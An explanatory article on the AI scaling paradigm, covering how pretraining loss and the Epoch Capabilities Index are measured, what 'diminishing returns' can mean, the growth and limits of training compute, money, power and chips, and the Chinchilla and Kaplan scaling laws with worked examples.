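# The four stages of the AI scaling paradigm (compute, synthetic data, pretraining and reinforcement learning) and the limits of each

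## What is scaled, and what diminishing returns means

Large language models are programs that read and write text; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on them. Since about 2020 their developers have improved them mainly by scaling, which means using more of a few resources on much the same kind of program. Scaling involves four things. Compute is the arithmetic that chips do, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation on decimal numbers. Synthetic data is training material that models write, rewrite or select to supplement human writing. Pretraining is the first and broadest phase of training. Reinforcement learning is a later phase, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Since 2024 people have argued over how close each of the four is to its limit, and much of the argument arises because they use the phrase "diminishing returns" for different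 claims.

### From raw text to an assistant

A company that wants to build an AI assistant starts with an enormous collection of text, such as web pages, books and program code. Software splits the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The model is a very long formula containing adjustable numbers called parameters. Meta's LLaMA-65B, from 2023, has 65 billion of them.

A model's parameters start out random, and so do its predictions. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes how pretraining changes this. The model receives a stretch of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program compares these probabilities with the token that did come next and computes a penalty. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out how to adjust each parameter so that the true text would have been slightly more probable.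 Pretraining repeats these steps across the whole collection of text. It needs no human labels because the text already contains the correct next token at each position.

The result is a base model, which does little but continue text. Given a question, it may answer or it may add more questions, since questions often come in lists. Post-training, which covers everything after pretraining, turns the model into an assistant. The company usually fine-tunes the model on examples of good answers first, then uses reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn to solve science problems, write code and be helpful and honest during reinforcement learning.

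Researchers disagree about how much of a model's finished ability comes from each phase. Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that, roughly, pretraining puts knowledge into the model, post-training lets the model access it, and the harness (the software around the model that gives it tools) lets the model apply it. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, gives pretraining more credit. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he describes the many other methods in modern AI as mostly ways of "harnessing" an intelligence that pretraining has already created.

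After training, the assistant still uses compute every time it answers. This is called test-time compute, and the assistant can use more of it by writing out a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, made test-time compute prominent. OpenAI researchers who worked on o1 told the investment firm Sequoia Capital that longer thinking let the model handle harder problems. Models like o1 are called reasoning models.

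Only two of the four "stages", pretraining and reinforcement learning, are phases of training. The other two, compute and synthetic data, are inputs. Developers use compute for pretraining, for generating synthetic data and for running the model's practice attempts in reinforcement learning. They use synthetic data as extra text in pretraining and as extra problems in reinforcement learning. A developer who is short of one resource can sometimes substitute another. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued in a November 2024 discussion on the economics site Econlib that developers may be able to extract more knowledge from each piece of data by using more compute, and that a good enough model can help to select or write the next model's data. Running out of human text would therefore hinder training but not necessarily stop it. A shortage of compute is harder to get around, since the substitutes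 need compute too.

### Loss, the measure of pretraining

The penalty in pretraining is the loss. Raschka explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model has read "I" and must predict the other three words, each of which is one token. The probabilities it gives the correct words, invented for this example, are below.

| True next token | Probability the model gave it | Natural logarithm |
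|---|---|---|
| really | 0.50 | −0.693 |
| like | 0.25 | −1.386 |
| chocolate | 0.10 | −2.303 |

The logarithms add up to −4.382. Dropping the minus sign and dividing by three gives a loss of 1.461. Lower is better, but a loss of zero would require certainty about every token. No model can have that, because the writer could have chosen a different word, such as "tea". The part of the loss that comes from this unpredictability is called the irreducible loss.

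Loss also appears in two closely related forms, perplexity and bits, which causes confusion. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Here it is about 4.3, which means the model's uncertainty equals that of a choice among 4.3 equally likely tokens. Pachocki treats perplexity and loss as equivalent, which is harmless for ranking models, since whatever lowers one lowers the other. Greene takes the logarithm to base 2 and gets bits. In the example the tokens take 1, 2 and 3.3 bits, so a file of 6.3 bits could in theory store all three for anyone who has the model. People who work on pretraining talk about compression because a model that predicts text better can also store it in fewer bits.

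Because of the logarithm, the change in loss depends on the ratio of the new probability to the old one. Raising "chocolate" from 0.10 to 0.20 lowers the average loss by 0.23, while raising "really" from 0.50 to 0.60, the same increase in probability, lowers it by only 0.06. Over a long text, if the loss falls by 0.05, the probability the model gives the true token rises by about 5% on average (a geometric mean). This small change can still matter, because the average includes both tokens that any model gets right and the few on which a proof or a program depends, and it does not show which of them improved.

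In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) names two weaknesses of loss as a general measure. He points out that it covers only pretraining and so leaves out "at least half the picture". Loss also depends on the test text and on how the software splits text into tokens. A model with longer tokens must predict more text at each step, so its loss per token can be higher even if it predicts the same page equally well.

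### The Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of the finished model

For finished models the usual evidence is benchmarks, standard sets of test questions. Each one is useful for a while, until the best models score near 100% and it no longer separates them. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with an approach that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) develops. It resembles the way examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and links them by one formula:

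expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

When capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how fast the score rises from there. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 points of capability on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. The same jump in score can therefore reflect a large or a modest gain in capability, depending on the benchmark.

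The ECI scale has no natural zero or unit. In its formula, adding 100 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. The zero and unit therefore have to be chosen, as with Celsius, and Epoch AI chose them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no maximum. A score of 155 means nothing by itself, but differences between scores are comparable, so a ten-point difference should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

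Gains that are equally impressive on the ECI may not be on another scale, so a claim that returns are shrinking has to specify the scale. For example, the evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can manage, in human working time. When the ECI began, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. If that relationship held, steady progress in ECI would be exponential progress in time horizon.

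Epoch AI warns that its index can give a highly specialised model a low score, and that developers can tune models to particular benchmarks. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* argues that no single order of difficulty fits both people and models, because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models. It replaces the index's single measure of capability with four.

ECI can also rise without an improvement in loss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among those with equally good base models, ECI rose over time at 52% of the pace of the best such models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). On that estimate, roughly half of the progress would not show up in the loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading closed models.

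### How the argument about a wall began

In early 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict how loss falls as models, data and compute grow. Developers could now forecast what a larger model would achieve before paying for it, and they built larger ones: GPT-3 the same year and GPT-4 in March 2023. Gwern estimates that each generation used something like a hundred times the compute of the one before. Then, in November 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, had fallen short of the company's hopes and that three leading developers were seeing diminishing returns. The turn to reinforcement learning was already under way, as o1 had appeared two months earlier. From then to June 2026 the highest ECI score rose by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, against 6 a year for the non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. These yearly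 rates don't measure returns, because spending grew over the same years. Measuring returns requires plotting results against the resource used, and Raschka still wishes for a version of OpenAI's loss chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

### Four claims under one name

The economist Scott Sumner took the Bloomberg report as support for his own suspicion. He wrote on Econlib that someone who has absorbed ten good economics textbooks would not know ten times as much after a hundred more, and probably not even twice as much. Gwern answered that this was true and that everyone in the field knew it: "The returns have always diminished, right from the start." In his view, the news would be a shortfall beyond the one that the scaling laws already predicted. These are different claims about diminishing returns, and there are at least two more.

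The mildest claim of diminishing returns is that each equal addition of a resource yields a smaller gain than the last. Scaling laws are power laws, in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another, and those that describe loss show this kind of diminishing returns from the start. In an invented example, every tenfold increase in compute removes a tenth of the reducible loss, which is the loss above the irreducible part.

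| Compute (units) | Reducible loss | Fall from the row above | Fall per unit added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | – | – |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.810 | 0.090 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.729 | 0.081 | 0.00009 |

The values in the last column fall sharply even though the scaling law holds exactly. Falling returns to each extra chip or book therefore don't show that scaling has reached a limit. Developers already knew returns would fall when they placed their orders.

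A stronger claim is that equal multiplications bring less improvement each time. The answer again depends on whether improvement is measured in absolute or proportional terms. In the table, the absolute falls shrink a little, from 0.100 to 0.081, but each tenfold step removes the same proportion. Foster's lecture slides, *LLM Scaling Laws*, show algebraically that such a law is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes. A bend in that line, with each multiplication removing a smaller proportion than the last, would be a sign of trouble. The ECI scores of finished models can show something similar. In Epoch AI's data on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder models of September 2024, the step from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters adds 10.4 points, while the step from 7 to 32 billion, nearly the same multiplication, adds 6.5. The margins of error on these scores are wide, and parameters are only one of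 the things a developer can multiply, so the example illustrates the claim but is weak evidence for it.

A big model can disappoint its makers even if the scaling curve has not bent. Gwern listed several things that the 2024 rumours of such disappointments might have meant. The new models might have used only ten times the compute of GPT-4, in which case modest gains were to be expected. They might have predicted text less well than the scaling formulas forecast. They might have predicted text as well as forecast, but benchmark scores no longer improved with prediction. Or the scores might have risen without impressing users. Only the second possibility, worse text prediction than forecast, would be a failure of the scaling law for loss.

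A third claim is that the curve flattens at a ceiling that no amount of the resource can raise. Loss does have a limit of this kind, called the irreducible loss, which can make progress look smaller than it is. If an irreducible loss of 1.5 is added to every row of the table, the total falls by only 11% from top to bottom, although the reducible part falls by 27%. Benchmarks also have a ceiling, at 100%, but this is a limit of the test and doesn't show what the model could do on a harder one. A period of slow progress doesn't prove there is a ceiling either. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

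Finally, the gain may not be worth its price. *When will language models be good enough?* compares language models to supersonic airliners. Engineers knew how to build them, and they halved the time of an Atlantic crossing, but they were too expensive and too noisy, and about sixty years later airliners still look like the Boeing 747. Larger language models could also prove not worth building, even if every scaling law holds. But growth can also remain worthwhile despite diminishing returns if the price falls far enough. Gwern's example is computing. Each operation achieves far less than it once did, since the Moon landings took less computation than a browser now uses to animate an icon, but computers matter far more because operations became so cheap. Whether a further tenfold increase is worth buying depends on what it costs and what people will pay for the result, and loss curves don't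 measure either.

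## How much compute goes into AI models, and what limits its growth

The cost of training a model depends first on how much arithmetic the training needs. For most pretraining, the compute in FLOP is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed during training.

### From parameters and tokens to chips and days

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To predict the next token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. Backpropagation needs about four more, because it calculates how the error depends on each parameter and on the signals that pass between the model's layers. The rule leaves out some smaller computations, such as comparing the tokens of a long text with one another. Meta trained LLaMA-65B on about 1.4 trillion tokens, which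 took about 6 × 65 billion × 1.4 trillion FLOP, or 5.5 × 10^23.

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these N counts only the active ones. Outsiders usually have to guess both N and D. In a comment under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov revised his estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models. He had supposed that they had about 650 billion active parameters and were trained on 120 tokens per active parameter, which takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP. In December 2026, after Anthropic disclosed a figure for its models, he lowered this to about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each, or 7 × 10^25 FLOP. The new estimate is about a quarter of the old one because halving the tokens per parameter halves the compute, and the smaller model roughly halves it again. A smaller model needs less compute for each token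 and, at a given ratio of tokens to parameters, trains on fewer tokens.

How long a training run takes depends on the number and speed of its chips. Analysts often measure computing capacity in Nvidia H100s, each of which can do about 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. No run reaches that speed, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. If each chip achieves 40% of its peak, it does 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, and 100,000 chips together do 4 × 10^19. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, it costs about $140 million.

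Chips run roughly twice as fast on 8-bit numbers. *My picture of the present in AI* calculates that 200,000 H100s working on 8-bit numbers for three months at 40% of peak speed would perform 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, and on this basis it estimates that Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's largest models, used about 10^27. This method estimates how much compute a developer's hardware could have supplied in a plausible time, which may be more than the developer used.

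### How fast compute has grown

The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Epoch AI estimates a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold for the yearly rate. The table compares this rate with others, including the growth rate of the total computing power available to OpenAI, from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

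| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute of frontier training runs, since 2020 | 5× |
| Cost of frontier training runs | 3.5× |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× |
| Length of frontier training runs, since 2020 | 1.4× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× |
| OpenAI's total computing power, 2023 to 2025 | about 4× |

Multiplying the growth in cost by the growth in performance per dollar gives 5.2, close to the growth in training compute. So most of the increase came from higher spending, and a smaller part from better performance per dollar. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then about doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

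Training compute also grew faster than the computing power of the chips that manufacturers sell. A developer can sustain this for a while by training each model for longer or acquiring a larger share of the world's chips, but both have limits.

### Money

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that computing hardware made up 47–65% of the cost of developing a model and energy only 2–6%, with staff accounting for most of the rest. Staff numbers have been doubling each year at OpenAI and growing 2.4-fold at Anthropic. Capital is a greater concern than staffing, for which *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* predicts no hard limit before 2033.

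Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

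Both companies rent most of their compute from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which build the data centres. These large cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and has recently grown about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In May 2026 Epoch AI expected all AI capital spending to approach a yearly rate of $1 trillion during the year, almost 1% of world output. AI spending already takes most of the operating profits of the cloud companies that lead the construction. These companies were able to reach today's level of spending by redirecting profits from their older businesses, but they would need another source of money, such as borrowing or income from AI, to multiply it by a large factor again.

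### Electricity

Electricity is a small part of the cost of a training run, so its price is not the main problem. The estimate for Mythos assumes 300 megawatts for 200,000 H100s, so the 100,000 chips in the earlier example would need 150 megawatts. Over 29 days they would use about 104 gigawatt-hours, which at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $8 million out of a total of $140 million. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of the run by only about 6%.

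The difficulty is getting enough power to one site quickly enough. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's data, the largest single sites are approaching one gigawatt, roughly what a million American homes use, and a gigawatt site takes about two years to build. The largest known site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028.

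So far construction has kept pace. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. OpenAI's internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027 would still mean very fast growth. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI reaches 12 gigawatts, its capacity will have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2025, down from threefold a year in the two years before.

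### Chips

An AI chip combines a logic die, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of very fast memory. Factories join them using a specialised process called advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that memory and packaging were in short supply in 2025, while logic dies were not a bottleneck. Manufacturers can therefore have spare capacity for making logic dies and still be unable to deliver more chips.

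Supply is still growing. The table shows chip sales growing 2.5-fold a year, so the computing power sold each quarter doubles in about nine months, though in 2023 it grew about sixfold. Some of this growth comes from better chips. Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, called TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their total computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI. Access to the best chips also varies by country. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that uses the company's own chips has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

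Arithmetic speed alone can understate how much a data centre can do for users, because the speed of a model's answers is often limited by memory and by the connections between chips. Epoch AI's index of inference capacity accounts for these limits. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power. But demand for tokens appears to be growing even faster. The price of renting a chip for an hour rose by about 30% in 2026, according to the May newsletter. This is good evidence of a shortage, since computer hardware normally gets cheaper to rent as it ages.

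### The time and coordination that one run needs

A developer short of chips can train for longer. Since 2020, the length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5), but Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months do not make economic sense.

A simple model explains why. Suppose the speed of the best cluster a developer can get grows 3.8-fold a year, and a run has to keep the cluster it started on. If one unit of compute is a year of training on today's cluster, an 18-month run started now delivers 1.5 units. If the developer waits nine months, the best cluster is 2.7 times as fast, and training on it for nine months delivers about 2.0 units by the same finishing date, a third more than the 18-month run. In general, if speed grows as e^(gt), with t in years, the best length for a run is 1/g years, which is nine months at 3.8-fold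 growth. Slower growth would make longer runs worthwhile.

On current trends, frontier training runs will last nine months by around 2027, though the estimate ranges from 2025 to 2029. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If runs stopped getting longer, that growth would slow from fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold, unless developers used more chips for each run.

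Getting the chips to work together on one training run is harder than buying them. In a typical large run, each chip works on part of a batch of text, then they all combine their adjustments to the parameters before starting the next batch, so one slow or broken chip holds up the rest. If each chip failed once in five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 would have a failure about every 26 minutes. Engineers save copies of the model as it trains and restart from the last one after a failure. Developers can spread a run over several sites, which eases the power shortage at each one, but the adjustments then have to travel long distances between batches.

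### Whether growth has to slow

Developers cannot multiply their spending forever, and Epoch AI has estimated when that could begin to matter. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. They can grow faster than the world's total by taking a larger share of it. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total.

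To keep up fourfold growth after that point, the world would have to more than double its spending on chips and data centres every year, even as chips improve. Even if spending only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the whole economy dramatically. It does not predict a sudden stop otherwise. Constant spending still adds chips each year, newer chips do more, and companies can train new models with the compute they have.

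The best reply is that revenue is growing quickly. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, add up the annualized revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic. The total tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026. The two companies' compute spending is about $90 billion a year, based on OpenAI's plan for 2026 and Anthropic's rate in the third quarter. Their revenue is now enough to cover that, though they have other costs. The revenue total is also somewhat inconsistent, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

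You and Bye describe a loop in which better models bring in more revenue, which buys more compute, which makes better models. They also consider that revenue growth in 2026 might be a single spurt, caused by coding agents becoming good enough for wide use. OpenAI's revenue followed a similar pattern after ChatGPT, growing more than tenfold in 2023 and then threefold in 2024. Growth shows faint signs of slowing within 2026, as combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again.

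Revenue makes a shortage of money less likely in the next year or two but does not remove the limit. You and Bye calculate that if revenue kept tripling, it would match the present world economy in about six years. So either growth slows before then or AI transforms the economy, and much the same two possibilities follow from the argument about compute. The disagreement is mostly about timing, on which Epoch AI itself has given different answers. On its trends page, it expects present trends to continue through 2030, while in its May newsletter it expects a change within the next few years.

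### What companies do with the rest of their compute

A single training run uses a small part of a large developer's compute. OpenAI ended 2025 with the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. If all of them ran at 40% of peak speed, they would complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 41 hours. Anthropic spent enough on compute in the third quarter of 2026 to pay for about seventy runs of that size at the price in the earlier example.

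Much of the rest goes to experiments. Researchers test changes on small models before risking them on a large one, and many changes don't help. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. Comparing the training compute of released models can therefore miss most of the compute used to develop them.

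Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives figures for the company's research and development compute during one week in July. About 6% went to safety work and about 12% to research and development that AI systems carried out, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The percentages exclude the compute that serves customers, and they divide research by its purpose and by who does it, so they can't be compared with Epoch AI's division of OpenAI's compute into experiments and final runs. One week may also be unrepresentative, particularly if a large run was under way.

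A fuller account would also include serving users. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies log every job on their chips and let an auditor check the totals. In their made-up example, a company uses 64% of its compute for research to improve capabilities and 19% to serve customers, while 7% sits idle. The first category includes experiments, training, generating data and the practice attempts of reinforcement learning. Some compute belongs in two categories, since a company may serve a customer and later train on the result.

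OpenAI's reported capacity probably excludes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Epoch AI estimates that including them would raise OpenAI's total by about 25%, and by 50% at most. These chips all serve users, so leaving them out makes research look like a larger share of compute than it is.

### The Claude models under 10^26 FLOP

In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each used less than 10^26 FLOP. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to backslashN.

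California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a training-compute threshold of 10^26 to define frontier models, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended such thresholds as a first filter for deciding which models need closer evaluation, and advised regulators to update them as the technology changed. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10^25.

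The disclosure does not fit well with fivefold growth a year. The largest training run in Epoch AI's data, for xAI's Grok 4 (released in July 2025), used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Fivefold annual growth from there would bring the largest runs to about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026, at least fifty times what most of that year's Claude models used. Anthropic had said in a statement published by Willison (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger.

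The word "most" may explain part of the gap. Nesov points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, could still have used more than 10^26, and he suggests 3 × 10^26 for the first version of Fable 5. Part may also come from error in the trend, since Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025. The disclosure is strong evidence that a model can reach the frontier without a record-sized run, but it gives little information about how large the largest runs have become.

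Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. 凤凰网 reports his view that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even with no limits on the pace of its research. He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need so much of it. These views are compatible because researchers find better algorithms largely by trying many ideas, and each trial uses compute. A shortage of chips could therefore slow progress even if the final training runs stopped growing.

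## How pretraining turns compute and data into lower loss

With a fixed amount of pretraining compute, a developer can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. Compute is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so doubling N means halving D. Researchers developed scaling laws partly to find the combination that gives the lowest loss.

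### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known scaling law comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted one formula to their final losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss and E is its irreducible part. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from its limited training data. A and B set how large these two terms start, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) compares a bigger model to a wider camera aperture and more data to a longer exposure, since either one brings out finer detail.

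People call this the Chinchilla formula, after a model that the team built to test its findings. Its constants needed correcting two years later.

| Symbol | What it describes | 2022 estimate | 2024 correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | Irreducible loss | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A | Amount of loss from limited size | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| a | How fast that loss falls with size | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | Amount of loss from limited data | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
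| b | How fast that loss falls with data | 0.285 | 0.366 |

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) corrects the formula's constants. It recovers the results of 240 training runs from the colours of the dots in one of the original charts, then fits the formula again. The DeepMind team's fitting program had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made it stop before it found the best constants. The 2022 paper also rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens.

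### The best split between size and data

A split is compute-optimal if no other division of the same compute between size and data gives a lower loss. Suppose a developer makes the model 1% larger and trains it on 1% fewer tokens. The size term falls by about a percent of itself, and the data term rises by about b percent of itself. At the best split these two changes cancel out, so

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

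Replacing D with C/(6N), where C is the training compute, and solving for N gives

N = G × (C/6)^(b/(a+b))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(a/(a+b))

where G = (aA/bB)^(1/(a+b)). If a and b were equal, both powers would be one half, and a hundredfold increase in compute would pay for a model ten times larger with ten times as much text. The corrected constants come close to this, with powers of 0.51 for size and 0.49 for data.

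Putting the best N and D back into the formula shows that the reducible loss falls as C^(−ab/(a+b)), or C^(−0.178). The table applies the corrected constants to three budgets.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 96 billion | 1.7 trillion | 0.143 | 1.960 | – |
| 10^25 | 312 billion | 5.3 trillion | 0.095 | 1.912 | 0.048 |
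| 10^26 | 1,016 billion | 16.4 trillion | 0.063 | 1.880 | 0.032 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes 34% of the reducible loss, or 30% with the 2022 constants. At the 34% rate, the absolute gain shrinks from 0.048 for one tenfold increase to 0.032 for the next, and halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times as much compute.

The formula also implies a limit. From the last row, even infinite compute could lower the loss by only another 0.063, which would raise the probability of the true token by about 6% on average. But the irreducible loss is estimated from where the fitted curve levels off, not observed directly, and the correction moved it by 0.124, about twice the reducible loss that remains at 10^26 FLOP. Like the loss itself, it depends on the test text and the tokens, so it can't serve as a floor for other companies' figures. A, B and the exponents describe one way of training,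 so a better algorithm can lower the loss without more compute.

### Why two laboratories gave different advice

Two years before Chinchilla, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported OpenAI's early scaling laws, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. It advised developers to train very large models on relatively little data and to stop well before the loss levelled off. For ten times the compute, it recommended a model 5.5 times larger but only 1.8 times as many tokens, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both about 3.2-fold.

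Most large models of the time followed the earlier advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. DeepMind's own Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on the same number of tokens as GPT-3. To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues used the same compute as Gopher to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and over four times the data (1.4 trillion tokens), or 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, more than seven points above Gopher.

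Gopher was trained on too little data for its size. With the corrected constants, the formula attributes 0.050 of Gopher's loss to its limited size and 0.132 to its limited data. For Chinchilla the two terms are nearly equal, at 0.081 and 0.075, and their sum is lower. The corrected formula gives an optimal size of 72 billion parameters for Gopher's compute, almost exactly Chinchilla's size. The 2022 constants gave only 40 billion, and at Chinchilla's scale they implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which conflicted with the team's other two methods.

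Hoffmann and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step adjusts the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training, which reduces the loss further. Kaplan and colleagues scheduled this decrease over about 130 billion tokens for every model. A loss measured partway through, while the learning rate was still high, made training on less data look worse than it would have been with a shorter schedule.

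*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) found a simpler cause. The 2020 study had left out the embedding parameters, which convert each token into the list of numbers the model works on. These are a small share of a large model, but they roughly double the total in a model with ten million other parameters. As a small model grows, its other parameters grow by a larger factor than its total, so leaving out the embeddings exaggerates how quickly the best model size grows with compute. Pearce and Song took the Chinchilla formula, excluded the embedding parameters from the count, and restricted it to the smaller models that Kaplan and colleagues had used. The best model size then grew as compute to the power of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the 0.73 reported in 2020.

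They also trained five models with at most 4.6 million parameters. Counting all the parameters gave a power of 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74. Changing the learning-rate schedule had a much smaller effect, in the opposite direction to what Hoffmann and colleagues had expected. This is good evidence that how parameters are counted explains most of the disagreement, though the schedule may matter more in larger models.

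The argument resumed in 2026. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab who used to lead safety research at OpenAI, covers both studies in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) and treats scaling laws mainly as a way to divide scarce compute between model size and data. According to 新智元's *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*, she discusses parameter counting as the mainstream explanation, while Diogo Almeida, who worked on large models at OpenAI at the time, says the original law was simply wrong because of a bug. The Chinese site attributes the error to the fixed token budget and the falling learning rate, much as Hoffmann and colleagues had. The participants still dispute the cause but agree that the 2020 advice produced models that were too large for their data.

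### Why the curve might be a power law

The Chinchilla formula describes the measurements without explaining them. Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* offers one explanation, based on how a model stores what it has learned. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the model's width. The model has to represent many more features of language than the list has numbers, so the features share space, which is called superposition, and interfere with one another. The loss from this interference falls in proportion to 1/width. Liu also argues that a model's layers reduce error mainly by averaging, just as averaging several rough measurements gives a more accurate one.

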